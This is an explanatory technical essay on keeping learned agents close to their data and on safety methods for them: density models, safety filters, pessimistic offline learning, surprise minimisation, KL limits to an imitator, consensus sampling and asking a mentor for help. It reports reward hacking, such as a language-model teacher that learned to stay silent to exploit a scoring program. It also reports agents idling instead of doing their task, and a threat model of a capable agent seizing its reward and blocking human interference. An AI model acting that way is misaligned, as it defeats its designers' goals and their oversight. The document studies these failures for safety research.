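Suppose engineers allow a warehouse robot to take an action in a state only if that state-action pair makes up at least 5% of its log, a density of 0.05. Two paths leave a junction, and the robot cannot turn around on either.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 and after | Lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Path 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

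A check of one step at a time selects path 1 because its first step is more familiar, with a density of 0.3 against 0.1 on path 2. The second step also passes, but at the third step the robot's only option has a density of 0.001, one-fiftieth of the limit. Averaging the first three densities would also have selected path 1, which averages 0.167 against 0.1 for path 2. A check of the lowest future density selects path 2.

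Looking a fixed number of steps ahead only postpones the problem. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample for every planning horizon. For a horizon of ten steps, it could be a robot on a line that earns a reward for moving right. Half the trips in the robot's log go ten steps left and stop, and the other half go ten steps right and then try one of 100 different actions. Each ordinary move makes up about 4.5% of the log, but each of the 100 final actions makes up only 0.045%. A planner that checks ten steps ahead finds ten familiar moves to the right and takes the first. The log contains no moves back to the left from there, so the robot has to continue to the end, where every action is rare.

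### The least familiar moment ahead

In control theory, a *Lyapunov function* gives each state a number, rather like an energy, that a controller can always keep from rising. Kang and colleagues build a similar function from the density of the log. Suppose the next state is a fixed function $f(s,a)$ of the current state and action, and let $P(s,a)$ be the density of a pair in the log. Their *Lyapunov density model* is

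$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\ \max_{t\ge 0}\ \big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The maximum is the value at the least familiar moment of a trajectory. Minimizing over all future actions selects the trajectory whose least familiar moment is as familiar as possible. At the junction, $G$ is 6.9 for path 1 and 2.3 for path 2. The density threshold of 0.05 corresponds to $G = 3.0$, so the robot may take only path 2.

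This formula gives the least restrictive member of a family of functions. A continuous function $G$ belongs to the family if it is never below $-\log P$ and if, after every state and action, at least one next action does not increase $G$.

Nobody has to list all the possible futures to calculate $G$. The calculation starts with $G=-\log P$ and repeats the update

$$G(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ \max\Big\{-\log P(s,a),\ \min_{a'}G\big(f(s,a),a'\big)\Big\}.$$

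On path 1, the high value at the third step moves back by one step in each round.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.2 | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| After one update | 1.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| After two updates | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Like Q-learning, this update passes values backwards, but it keeps only the worst value instead of adding rewards together. A long familiar stretch therefore cannot make up for one very unfamiliar step.

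If $G(s,a)\le-\log c$ for the robot's first action, then some sequence of later actions keeps the density at or above $c$ forever. The controller can follow such a sequence by checking $G$ for one action at a time, because the updates to $G$ already account for the densities at later steps.

The size of the region where the robot can stay depends on how the engineers collected the log. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple system that spirals outwards unless a controller pushes it back. When the log came from random pushes that averaged zero, it covered the whole area but lacked the actions needed to keep the system in most of it, so the system could stay within densely logged states only in a tiny region near the centre. When the log came from a noisy controller that stabilized the system, it could stay in almost all of the dense region.

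### How errors weaken the guarantee

In practice, engineers have to estimate both $P$ and $G$ from the log. Kang and colleagues prove that a weaker guarantee survives. If the system eventually settles down, so that looking further ahead makes almost no difference to $G$, the guarantee becomes

$$\log P(s_t,a_t)\ \ge\ \log c-\frac{E\,e^{\epsilon_p}}{c}-\epsilon_p.$$

Here $\epsilon_p$ is the largest error in the estimated log density, and $E$ collects the errors from learning $G$. These errors matter more in a system that can move from rarely logged states to common ones, because the learning procedure fits common states best.

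Dividing by $c$ makes the guarantee much weaker for rare states. If $E$ is 0.05 and $\epsilon_p$ is 0.1, a limit of 0.05 guarantees a density of about 0.015, but a limit of 0.01 guarantees only about 0.00004.

For systems that do not settle, the proof needs a discount factor, which makes the guarantee weaken over time. With a factor of 0.99 and no other errors, a limit of 0.05 guarantees only that the density is at least 0.0003 after 100 steps.

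The learned $G$ can also be wrong about actions missing from the log, which are the ones it is supposed to rule out. Kang and colleagues reduce this risk by adding the extra term from Conservative Q-learning with its sign reversed, so that training raises $G$ for unlogged actions. Even a perfect $G$ would not guarantee good predictions, since a model can be wrong about familiar states. It would not guarantee safety either, since the robot that scrapes the same fire door on every trip never leaves its data.

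### The hopper that stood still

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. A one-legged hopper had to reach a target position, a lunar lander had to touch down on a pad, and an insulin controller had to keep a patient's blood sugar near a set level. In each task, a planner chose actions using a model learned from a fixed log of between 1 million and 8.5 million transitions. The researchers compared four versions of the planner, one with no constraint and three with a limit on either $G$, the density of the next step, or ensemble disagreement.

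The unconstrained planner rarely succeeded. The density and disagreement limits helped, and the limit on $G$ earned the highest reward in all three tasks.

Two details of the set-up favoured $G$. Every planner looked only one step ahead, so only $G$ provided information about the more distant future. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers also manually assigned a low density to the points where an episode had ended early, typically in a fall or a crash, so $G$ was trained on some information about failure as well as familiarity.

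The hopper's behavior depended heavily on how strict the limit was. With a very lenient limit, it exploited errors in the model and fell over. With a moderate one, it hopped to its target. With the strictest limit, it stood still, so it stayed safe and within its data but did not accomplish the task.

A warehouse robot could do the same. Suppose it spends 40% of its logged time on the charger, and no other state-action pair makes up more than 10% of the log. With a limit of 0.2, the robot may only charge.

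### Filters that treat uncertainty as a failure

A *safety filter* lets another policy, or a person with a joystick, control the robot and takes over only when the next action would lead to trouble. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* describes an early filter that works with any policy and keeps the robot close to a set of safe demonstrations. Later filters use a learned world model to predict trouble further ahead. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that identifies situations in which a robot will spill the contents of a bag whatever it does next, and takes over before the robot gets into one.

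Such a filter is only as reliable as its world model's predictions. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two forbidden regions. The training data did not show the car entering one of these regions. When the car was made to drive into that region in the model's simulation, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place outside. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car continue.

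A density check on the predicted state would not have caught the error, because that state looked familiar. Seo and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty about the transition. They train an ensemble of networks to predict the next state, then subtract the average randomness of the individual predictions from the randomness of all the predictions combined. The difference is large when the networks' predictions differ, but not when they all predict the same random spread of outcomes.

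Their filter, UNISafe, gives each imagined step a margin,

$$\min\{\ell,\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\ell$ is negative in a known kind of failure, $u$ is the uncertainty, $\epsilon$ is the highest uncertainty the engineers allow and $\kappa$ is a scaling factor. A negative margin counts as a failure, whichever term caused it. The filter then looks for the future whose worst margin is as high as possible, which is the calculation for $G$ with the signs reversed.

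Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.3, $\kappa$ is 1 and no known failure is near. A hard push on a wooden block has an uncertainty of 0.1 now but leads unavoidably to a step with an uncertainty of 0.5, so its worst margin is −0.2. A gentle push never has an uncertainty above 0.2, so its worst margin is 0.1. The filter blocks the hard push at once, even though the push itself is familiar.

Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ using conformal prediction on whole trajectories held out of training. As with other conformal thresholds, this limits false alarms but not missed dangers.

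The researchers tested UNISafe on three camera-based tasks, in simulation and on a real robot arm. In one, a person steered the arm in a game of Jenga, where players pull blocks out of a tower. The tower can fall in far more ways than any training set will include. The filter prevented failures even though its world model had learned from limited data.

Like Frauenknecht and colleagues' filter, UNISafe treats uncertain steps as dangerous. It may reject a safe move if the game requires a block that the arm has never touched. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that too strict a threshold makes the filter overly cautious.

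### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Lyapunov density models and safety filters are designed to keep a robot near its data. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning often has the same effect as a by-product of pessimism. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on logs after replacing the true rewards with zeros or random numbers, or multiplying them by −1. Many of the agents still performed well.

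The table gives results for a simulated hopper whose task was to move forward as fast as possible without falling. ATAC and PSPI are pessimistic learning methods. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Log and method | Logged behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half-trained policy, ATAC | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Many policies, ATAC | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
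| Many policies, PSPI | 15.0 | 101.4 | 32.4 | 46.9 | 31.0 |

In the first row, all three wrong rewards led to better results than the true one. The logged policy stayed upright for an average of 457 out of 1,000 steps, while the ATAC agents with wrong rewards stayed upright for at least 997.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves a different problem from the one its designers set. It maximizes whatever reward the log contains, subject to almost never leaving the states and actions in the log. They call this tendency the *survival instinct*, and it results from the low values that pessimism gives to anything outside the data.

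Staying within the data leads to good behaviour only if the data are favourably biased. Formally, every policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward must also do nearly as well as possible on the true one. This can hold even when the data record poor behaviour. In a small grid world, for example, the true reward was +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recording stopped early whenever an agent touched the lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic learner could therefore stay within the data indefinitely only by going to the key. It learned to do so with all three wrong rewards, while a learner that only imitated the data failed.

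The hopper's log had a similar bias, because episodes ended when the hopper fell, so long episodes tended to be good ones. The researchers strengthened this bias by deleting the transitions in which the hopper fell, so falling always took an agent outside its data. They also tested up to four degrees of pessimism for each agent and kept the one with the best true score, which gave the true reward some influence on agents that never trained on it.

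The log from many policies contained more ways to stay upright, and agents trained with the wrong rewards did worse on it. In the last row of the table, the PSPI agents stayed upright for all 1,000 steps with both the true reward and the negated one, but they scored 101 with the true reward and 31 with the negated one. A hopper earns one point per step for staying upright, so standing still for the whole episode would score about 31. The agents with the negated reward had probably learned to stand still.

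The effect disappeared in some tasks and with some methods. A simulated runner's episodes all had the same length, so length did not separate better episodes from worse ones, and agents trained with wrong rewards usually did no better than imitation. On a log from a half-trained walker, Conservative Q-learning scored 81 with the true reward but 2, 1 and 15 with zero, random and negated rewards.

Li and colleagues also tested whether pessimism can keep an agent safe without an explicit safety rule. They deleted every unsafe transition from the logs for 16 navigation tasks and trained ATAC on the rest. ATAC exceeded the limit on unsafe behaviour in seven tasks. The best specialized safety method for each task exceeded it in nine, although these methods could also learn from the unsafe transitions.

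The researchers warn that the bias can also conflict with what the user wants, and give social prejudice in the data as an example. A pessimistic agent may then behave badly even with the correct reward, and changing the rewards will not easily fix this.

The way trips are recorded could bias a warehouse robot towards wandering instead of delivering. Suppose the log of each trip stops when the robot delivers its parcel, without marking the delivery as a success. The fastest deliveries then produce the shortest logs, so a robot that wanders can stay within its data for longer than one that delivers. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their robot-arm tasks by marking each success as a state in which the agent could remain forever.

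### Rewarding an agent for low surprise

An agent can also receive familiarity as its only reward. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, give an agent the reward

$$r_t=\log p_{t-1}(s_t),$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is a density that the program fits to the states the agent has met so far in the current episode. The reward is high when a new state resembles these earlier ones. The name SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning.

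The reference data here are the agent's own recent experience, so its actions change what counts as familiar. When a robot moves into a new room, its observations are surprising at first, but after a while they dominate the density and earn the robot a high reward. The program passes a summary of the current density to the policy so the policy can account for this effect.

SMiRL also adds up surprise over time, while a Lyapunov density model's value depends only on the worst moment. Suppose the third step of path 1 led to a place with a density of 0.3 where the robot could stay, and the densities did not change. Path 1 would then have less total surprise than path 2 after three more steps. A SMiRL agent could accept the unfamiliar step because less surprising ones follow, but a minimum density of 0.05 would forbid it.

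Berseth and colleagues observed this kind of trade-off in a maze with pursuers. The agent faced more surprise early on as it searched for a door whose position changed between episodes, then reached a room the pursuers could not enter. It discovered this strategy only after the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places.

In other tests, agents learned useful behaviour just by seeking low surprise. One learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, because a nearly empty board changes less than one that is filling up with blocks. Agents also learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom and, in a simulated humanoid body, to brace at the edge of a cliff. Agents that sought novelty did badly in these tasks. They built increasingly varied piles of blocks in Tetris and jumped off the cliff in the humanoid task.

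The researchers chose these environments because they are *unstable*, meaning that surprising things happen even if the agent does nothing purposeful. To measure instability, they compared the *entropy*, or unpredictability, of the states under a random policy, a novelty-seeking policy and SMiRL. In Tetris, the novelty seeker's entropy was only 1.5 units above the random policy's, while SMiRL's was 11.9 below it. Random play was therefore almost as disordered as novelty seeking, and making the states more predictable took skill. In the Atari game Berzerk, the novelty seeker's entropy was 17.2 units above the random policy's, and SMiRL's was only 2.9 below it. For this reason, Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly in most Atari games.

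### The dark room

An agent that minimizes surprise can stay where nothing happens. If every observation in a room is the same, the agent soon predicts them all perfectly and cannot gain by learning anything else. This objection to minimizing surprise, called the *dark-room problem*, predates SMiRL. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2012 paper on it by Karl Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark.

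Fickinger and colleagues tested the objection in a grid world of four rooms, some empty and some with randomly flashing lights. The SMiRL agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall. In several video games it hid from enemies instead of fighting them. It did best in Freeway, where avoiding surprise mostly means not getting hit by a car.

One reply is that the real world has few dark rooms. A robot that stands in the rain gets wet, and one that never charges its battery stops working, so an agent may have to build a shelter or find a charger to keep its surroundings predictable. This reply works for Tetris but is weaker for the warehouse, whose owners have already made it as orderly as possible. A robot there could keep its surroundings predictable by staying parked on its charger.

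Another way to avoid this problem is through the choice of reference data. In Tetris, Berseth and colleagues initialised the density with an image of a desired pattern, such as a checkerboard, and the agent tried to arrange the blocks to match. If the reference data contain only busy behaviour, an empty room is unfamiliar. But the familiarity score then works much like a task description, and someone has to supply the examples.

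Fickinger and colleagues keep the dark rooms and add an opponent. Two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy is rewarded for low surprise. The Explore policy is rewarded for the surprise that follows during the Control policy's turn, so it learns to leave the agent in situations that are hard to control. In successive phases of training in the grid world, the Control policy learned to go to an empty room, the Explore policy learned to go back to the flashing lights, and the Control policy then learned to lock the door.

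During training, the combined agent visited all four rooms. It visited more rooms per episode than SMiRL or the novelty-seeking methods, which can get stuck watching random noise. It also scored higher than the other agents in three of four Atari games, although none of the agents had trained on the score.

These results do not refute the dark-room objection, because the Control policy still heads for the dark room whenever it can, and the activity comes from the Explore policy. The proof that the two policies together cover the whole environment assumes that a dark room is always a fixed number of steps away. The pair is also unsuitable for a robot near an open lift shaft, since the Explore policy would earn its reward by creating situations that the Control policy might not recover from.

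### Competence or inactivity

Engineers can test whether a low novelty score is evidence of competence in an environment by running a policy that does nothing and recording its score. A Tetris player that never moves a block soon has a disorderly board, and a hopper that gives its leg no commands falls over. An agent in these environments has to act skilfully to stay among familiar states, so a low score is evidence of competence. A warehouse robot that never leaves its charger has a low score, so a low score in that environment is not evidence that a robot can deliver parcels.

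The skill that keeps an agent among familiar states may not be the one its designers want. The hoppers with negated rewards balanced for 1,000 steps, which takes control of the leg, but they made almost no progress. Li and colleagues suggest training an agent with wrong rewards alongside the normal one. If the two perform equally well, the performance comes from the data and the pessimism rather than from pursuing the reward.

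The number of alarms therefore means little without a separate measure of task performance. If alarms fall by half while the robot still delivers as many parcels, it may have found a more predictable way to work. If deliveries also fall by half, it may just be spending more time on the charger. A monitor that scores whole trips could detect the extra charging, because no delivery in the log includes an hour of it, but a monitor that scores one state at a time could not.

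Doing nothing is sometimes the right choice. A robot that comes to an open lift shaft should stop, but its parcel will stay there until someone learns that the robot needs help.

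## Unprecedented situations and requests for help

A density limit keeps a robot near the states in its log. Engineers can instead keep its actions close to those of a skilled operator they trust. They record the operator steering the robot, train a model to imitate the operator, and let the robot pursue reward as long as its behaviour stays close to the imitator's. Developers of language models often work this way. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training such models, Lambert describes a step that maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

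The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here between two policies. If the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the imitator takes it with probability $\beta(a)$, the agent's divergence from the imitator is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

Suppose the robot can wait at a locked fire door or force it, and the imitator forces it 0.1% of the time. If the agent forces it half the time, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.001)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.999)\approx 2.8$ nats. If the agent always forces it, the divergence is $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ nats. If the imitator never forced the door, any agent that sometimes did would have infinite divergence, so any finite limit on the divergence would rule out forcing the door.

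### Close to the imitator, far from the person

That last property makes a KL limit attractive for safety, but it depends on the imitator giving zero probability to anything the operator would never do. Suppose the operator never forces the door, while the imitator and the agent both force it 1% of the time. Then the agent's divergence from the imitator is zero and the operator's is only 0.01 nats, but the agent's divergence from the operator is infinite.

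Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that this gap is widest in situations that have never occurred before. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator cannot rule much out, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take.
2. An agent trained for reward can find those actions and take them far more often than the imitator would.
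3. Plans that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
4. An imitator that favours simple explanations is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

The conclusion is worrying only if near-maximal reward is a bad outcome, as it would be if a robot got a point for each parcel it scanned and could scan the same parcel all day. Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about a highly capable agent that takes control of its own reward and prevents people from interfering.

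### What the theorem establishes

The proof concerns a *Bayesian* imitator, which keeps many candidate models of the person, gives more weight to those that predicted well, and averages their predictions. In the theory, the candidates include every computable model, and each extra bit of program length halves a model's starting weight.

Suppose any candidate model is altered by adding the rule "once a forklift has tipped over, do whatever earns the most reward". Until a forklift tips over, the altered model makes the same predictions as the original, so data can't lower its weight relative to the original's. If the rule adds 20 bits to a model's description, the altered models together hold at least about a millionth of the total weight. Once a forklift tips over, an agent can follow the reward-seeking plan while diverging from the imitator by at most $20\ln 2\approx 14$ nats in total. Most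 of this divergence comes early, and later steps add almost nothing, because the altered models gain weight in the imitator as the agent keeps behaving the way they predict.

In Theorem 1, Cohen and colleagues prove that whenever an unprecedented event occurs, there is a policy with expected utility as close as desired to the best achievable, whose divergence from the imitator over the whole remaining period is below a fixed multiple of

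$$d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi).$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the utility function, $E$ is the event and $d$ is a small constant. The last term comes from describing the product of the target utility $v$ and the probability $\xi$ that the Bayesian mixture gave to the history so far. This term can be large, but there is some freedom to choose a target that makes the product a simple number.

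No real program can consider every computable model. The theorem also measures utility according to the Bayesian mixture's predictions of the world, and it proves that a suitable policy exists, not that training will find one. The main practical implication is that more training data helps only by making simple events less likely to be unprecedented. The amount of data does not appear in the bound. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, another year of recordings might include a tipped forklift but still no flood.

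Replacing KL divergence with another measure can be worse. A 1% limit on total variation distance (the largest difference in any event's probability) would let the agent force the door 1% of the time even if the imitator copied the operator perfectly. The likelihood-ratio caps in conformal policy control avoid this problem, but they assume a safe policy with known probabilities rather than a learned imitation of one.

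### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model from 2023. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. A separate program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the score as its reward. The unmodified Mixtral also served as the imitator. The researchers gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation and designed its network so that it could not exceed the budget.

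The agents learned to say nothing as the teacher, because the student then usually says nothing too. An empty reply scores 0.5 and takes up almost no space, so many fit into a conversation of fixed length. The agent with a budget of 20 nats could establish this pattern reliably, and it also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The agent with 10 nats succeeded less often. Both agents used much of their budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence.

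GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of conversations. The less optimized teacher usually won.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 85% | Mixtral, 71% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 89% | Mixtral, 96% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82% | 10-nat agent, 86% |

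The experiment supports the claim that an imitator assigns some probability to behaviour unlike the person's, and that an agent can exploit this. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the imitator does only once in $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the imitator had learned from.

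The results also fit the claim that simple behaviour adds little KL divergence. They do not show whether high-reward plans are generally simple, because silence earned a high reward here only due to a quirk of the scoring program. The researchers did not compare familiar situations with unprecedented ones either. A chat between a teacher and a student is ordinary material for a language model, so the experiment shows that a KL limit can be weak even in familiar situations, but not that it becomes weaker when something new happens.

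Stating the limit per word can also make it look stricter than it is. Over 200 words, 20 nats is only 0.1 nats per word. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. An agent uses nats once to change its behaviour and then benefits for the rest of the conversation.

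Cohen and colleagues considered the systems of the time too weak to show the full failure. Much stronger models now exist, so that judgement may be out of date.

### Other evidence on KL limits

A KL limit can also fail when the imitator is perfect. Suppose the imitator takes some action once in a million times, and the reward program mistakenly gives that action a million points. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the imitator has a divergence of only 0.08 nats, but gains about 10,000 points on average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when reward errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. When errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty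 makes the best policy more useful. The reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

KL limits help in ordinary training. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without a reference model on language models of several sizes. Well-tuned KL limits kept the trained model close to its reference, while training without a reference was fragile. The limit that worked depended on the model, so engineers can't copy a number from one system to another. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still describes limiting drift from a trusted reference as a central defence.

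*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from instead steering training towards regions where small changes to the model barely affect its performance. The reward model tends to be more accurate in those regions. All four papers address errors in the reward, so they don't settle whether an imitator's ignorance of new situations is a problem in practice.

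### Taking the lowest probability

Cohen and colleagues propose fixing this by changing the imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already described one that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do. In the table, three models disagree about a robot at a junction.

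| | Left | Right | Force the door | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Model B | 50% | 49% | 1% | |
| Model C | 60% | 20% | 20% | |
| Average of the three | 60% | 33% | 7% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 20% | 0% | 30% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator with equal weights would force the door 7% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never does so on its own initiative, because model A rules it out.

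A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of all models at least as probable as it, including itself. With weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% and an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the imitator keeps only the first three models. With a smaller $\alpha$, the imitator keeps more models, so it is safer but asks for help more often.

If the true model of the person stays in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so any KL budget it meets for the imitator also holds for the person. If the person would never force the door, the agent can't either. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true model's starting weight. For example,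 if the starting weight is 1% and the engineers accept a 5% chance that the true model drops out, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that requests become rarer. If $\theta_t$ is the chance of asking at step $t$, $w$ is the true model's starting weight and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big]\ \le\ |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

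The sum of cubes can be finite even if the agent never stops asking. If the chance of asking fell as $1/\sqrt t$, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and keep asking at a declining rate. The bound is also very loose. In the example above, with four actions and an $\alpha$ of 0.0005, it would allow the robot to ask at every step for 77 trillion steps.

The imitator did far better in a small simulation. It learned to pass on restaurant preferences for three clients of a travel agency, who would quit if their recommendations clearly came from the wrong pattern. It had about half a million candidate models, which always included the true one. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so it asked on about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

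That last condition is hard to meet outside a simulation, since no computer model of a person is exactly right. Engineers would also have to estimate the true model's starting weight to choose $\alpha$. The calculation is intractable for realistic sets of models, and Cohen and colleagues could not test an agent that used this imitator as its reference. They suggest that an ensemble of networks might approximate the plausible set, but are reluctant to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there is strong reason to think the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

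### Answers that several models could have given

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that existing models can run. It combines $k$ models. The engineers hope that at least $s$ of them are safe but don't know which. The method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model, then calculates the answer's probability under every model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections, it gives no answer.

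If three models, two of them presumed safe, give an answer probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%, it has an 83% chance of acceptance. If one model gives it 50% and the other two give it 0.01% each, the chance of acceptance is about 0.06%. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any definition of unsafe, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most $R$ times the average chance under the $s$ safest models.

The method was tested on 30 requests for images. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in images that looked just as ordinary. Picking a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time, but the method never returned one. It left 37% of requests unanswered when limited to one attempt, but answered all of them when allowed four. This was an easy case, because the tampered source was certain to produce its own image and the other two would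 almost never produce the same one.

The greatest obstacle is that even safe models may rarely agree on a long answer. Two models that share 90% of their probability at each of 100 steps can share as little as $0.9^{100}$, or 0.003%, over the whole sequence. A method that stops whenever models disagree might almost never act. It is better suited to short decisions such as "left or right". Kalai and colleagues leave the study of agents that act repeatedly to future work and note that small risks can accumulate over many answers.

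### Learning from a mentor

The pessimistic imitator asks for help when its models of the person disagree. An agent can also ask when its situation is too far from any in which it has received advice, so that a novelty monitor triggers the request. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this rule for an agent that may make an irreparable mistake at any step. The agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. The agent never observes how dangerous an action was, since in reality people see only whether a disaster happened, not how probable it was.

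Access to a mentor does not by itself prevent catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the possible states fall into 10,000 groups, and advice about one group gives no information about the others. If the agent runs for a million steps and asks 1,000 times, it must guess in at least 90% of the groups. If half of its guesses are wrong and wrong guesses carry an average risk of one in 40,000, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

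To get a positive result, the researchers assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They also assume *local generalization*, which limits the harm from using advice in a similar state. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. For any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\ \le\ L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

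If $L$ is 0.1 and the states are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's action from one state to the other changes the risk by at most 0.2 percentage points. The agent needs to know the distance between two states, but not $L$.

At each step, the agent proposes an action based on the policies that have best matched the mentor so far. It then finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor recommended the same action. If that state is further away than a threshold, the agent asks the mentor and follows the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. The same state can therefore be familiar for one action and unfamiliar for another. For example, a robot that has often been told to drive straight on at a junction may still have to ask before it turns.

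The agent also asks for help at random moments, and the answers help it learn which policies match the mentor. This learning limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one. In the proof, the total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero as the planned number of steps grows, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. A robot with a longer mission needs a stricter threshold because it has more opportunities to make a fatal mistake.

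*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions determine their later states. It measures regret by comparing the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If a robot falls down a lift shaft on its first step, it is compared with a mentor who is still delivering parcels, not one starting from the bottom of the shaft. An early mistake can lose the reward of the entire mission, so the total risk has to shrink, not just the average risk per step.

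For states described by $n$ numbers and a mission of $T$ steps, both the regret and the number of requests grow no faster than about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table gives this quantity for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers that describe a state | Value of the bound | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

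The guarantee is therefore nearly meaningless for a robot with a camera, unless something compresses its images into a few relevant numbers. The agent in the proof starts with no knowledge, so an initial set of recordings could reduce the number of requests for help.

The theory also assumes a perfect measure of distance between states. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. In one of their examples, a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1-millimetre spot. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a useful measure would have to place the two spots far apart.

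Earlier experiments used rougher rules. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe systems that hand control to a person when a learned estimate of their own error passes a threshold. One version keeps asking for help until the estimate falls below a second, lower threshold. It makes more requests in total but interrupts the person less often, which may suit someone with other work to do. All these systems operated in environments that restart after a failure.

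### The price of a request

A request for help takes up someone's time, so engineers may want to deduct points from the agent's reward for each one. Suppose the robot earns 6 points for a delivery through the north corridor and 7 through the south, but has to ask for help on half of its trips south. If each request loses it 4 points, the robot averages only 5 points on the south route, so it goes north.

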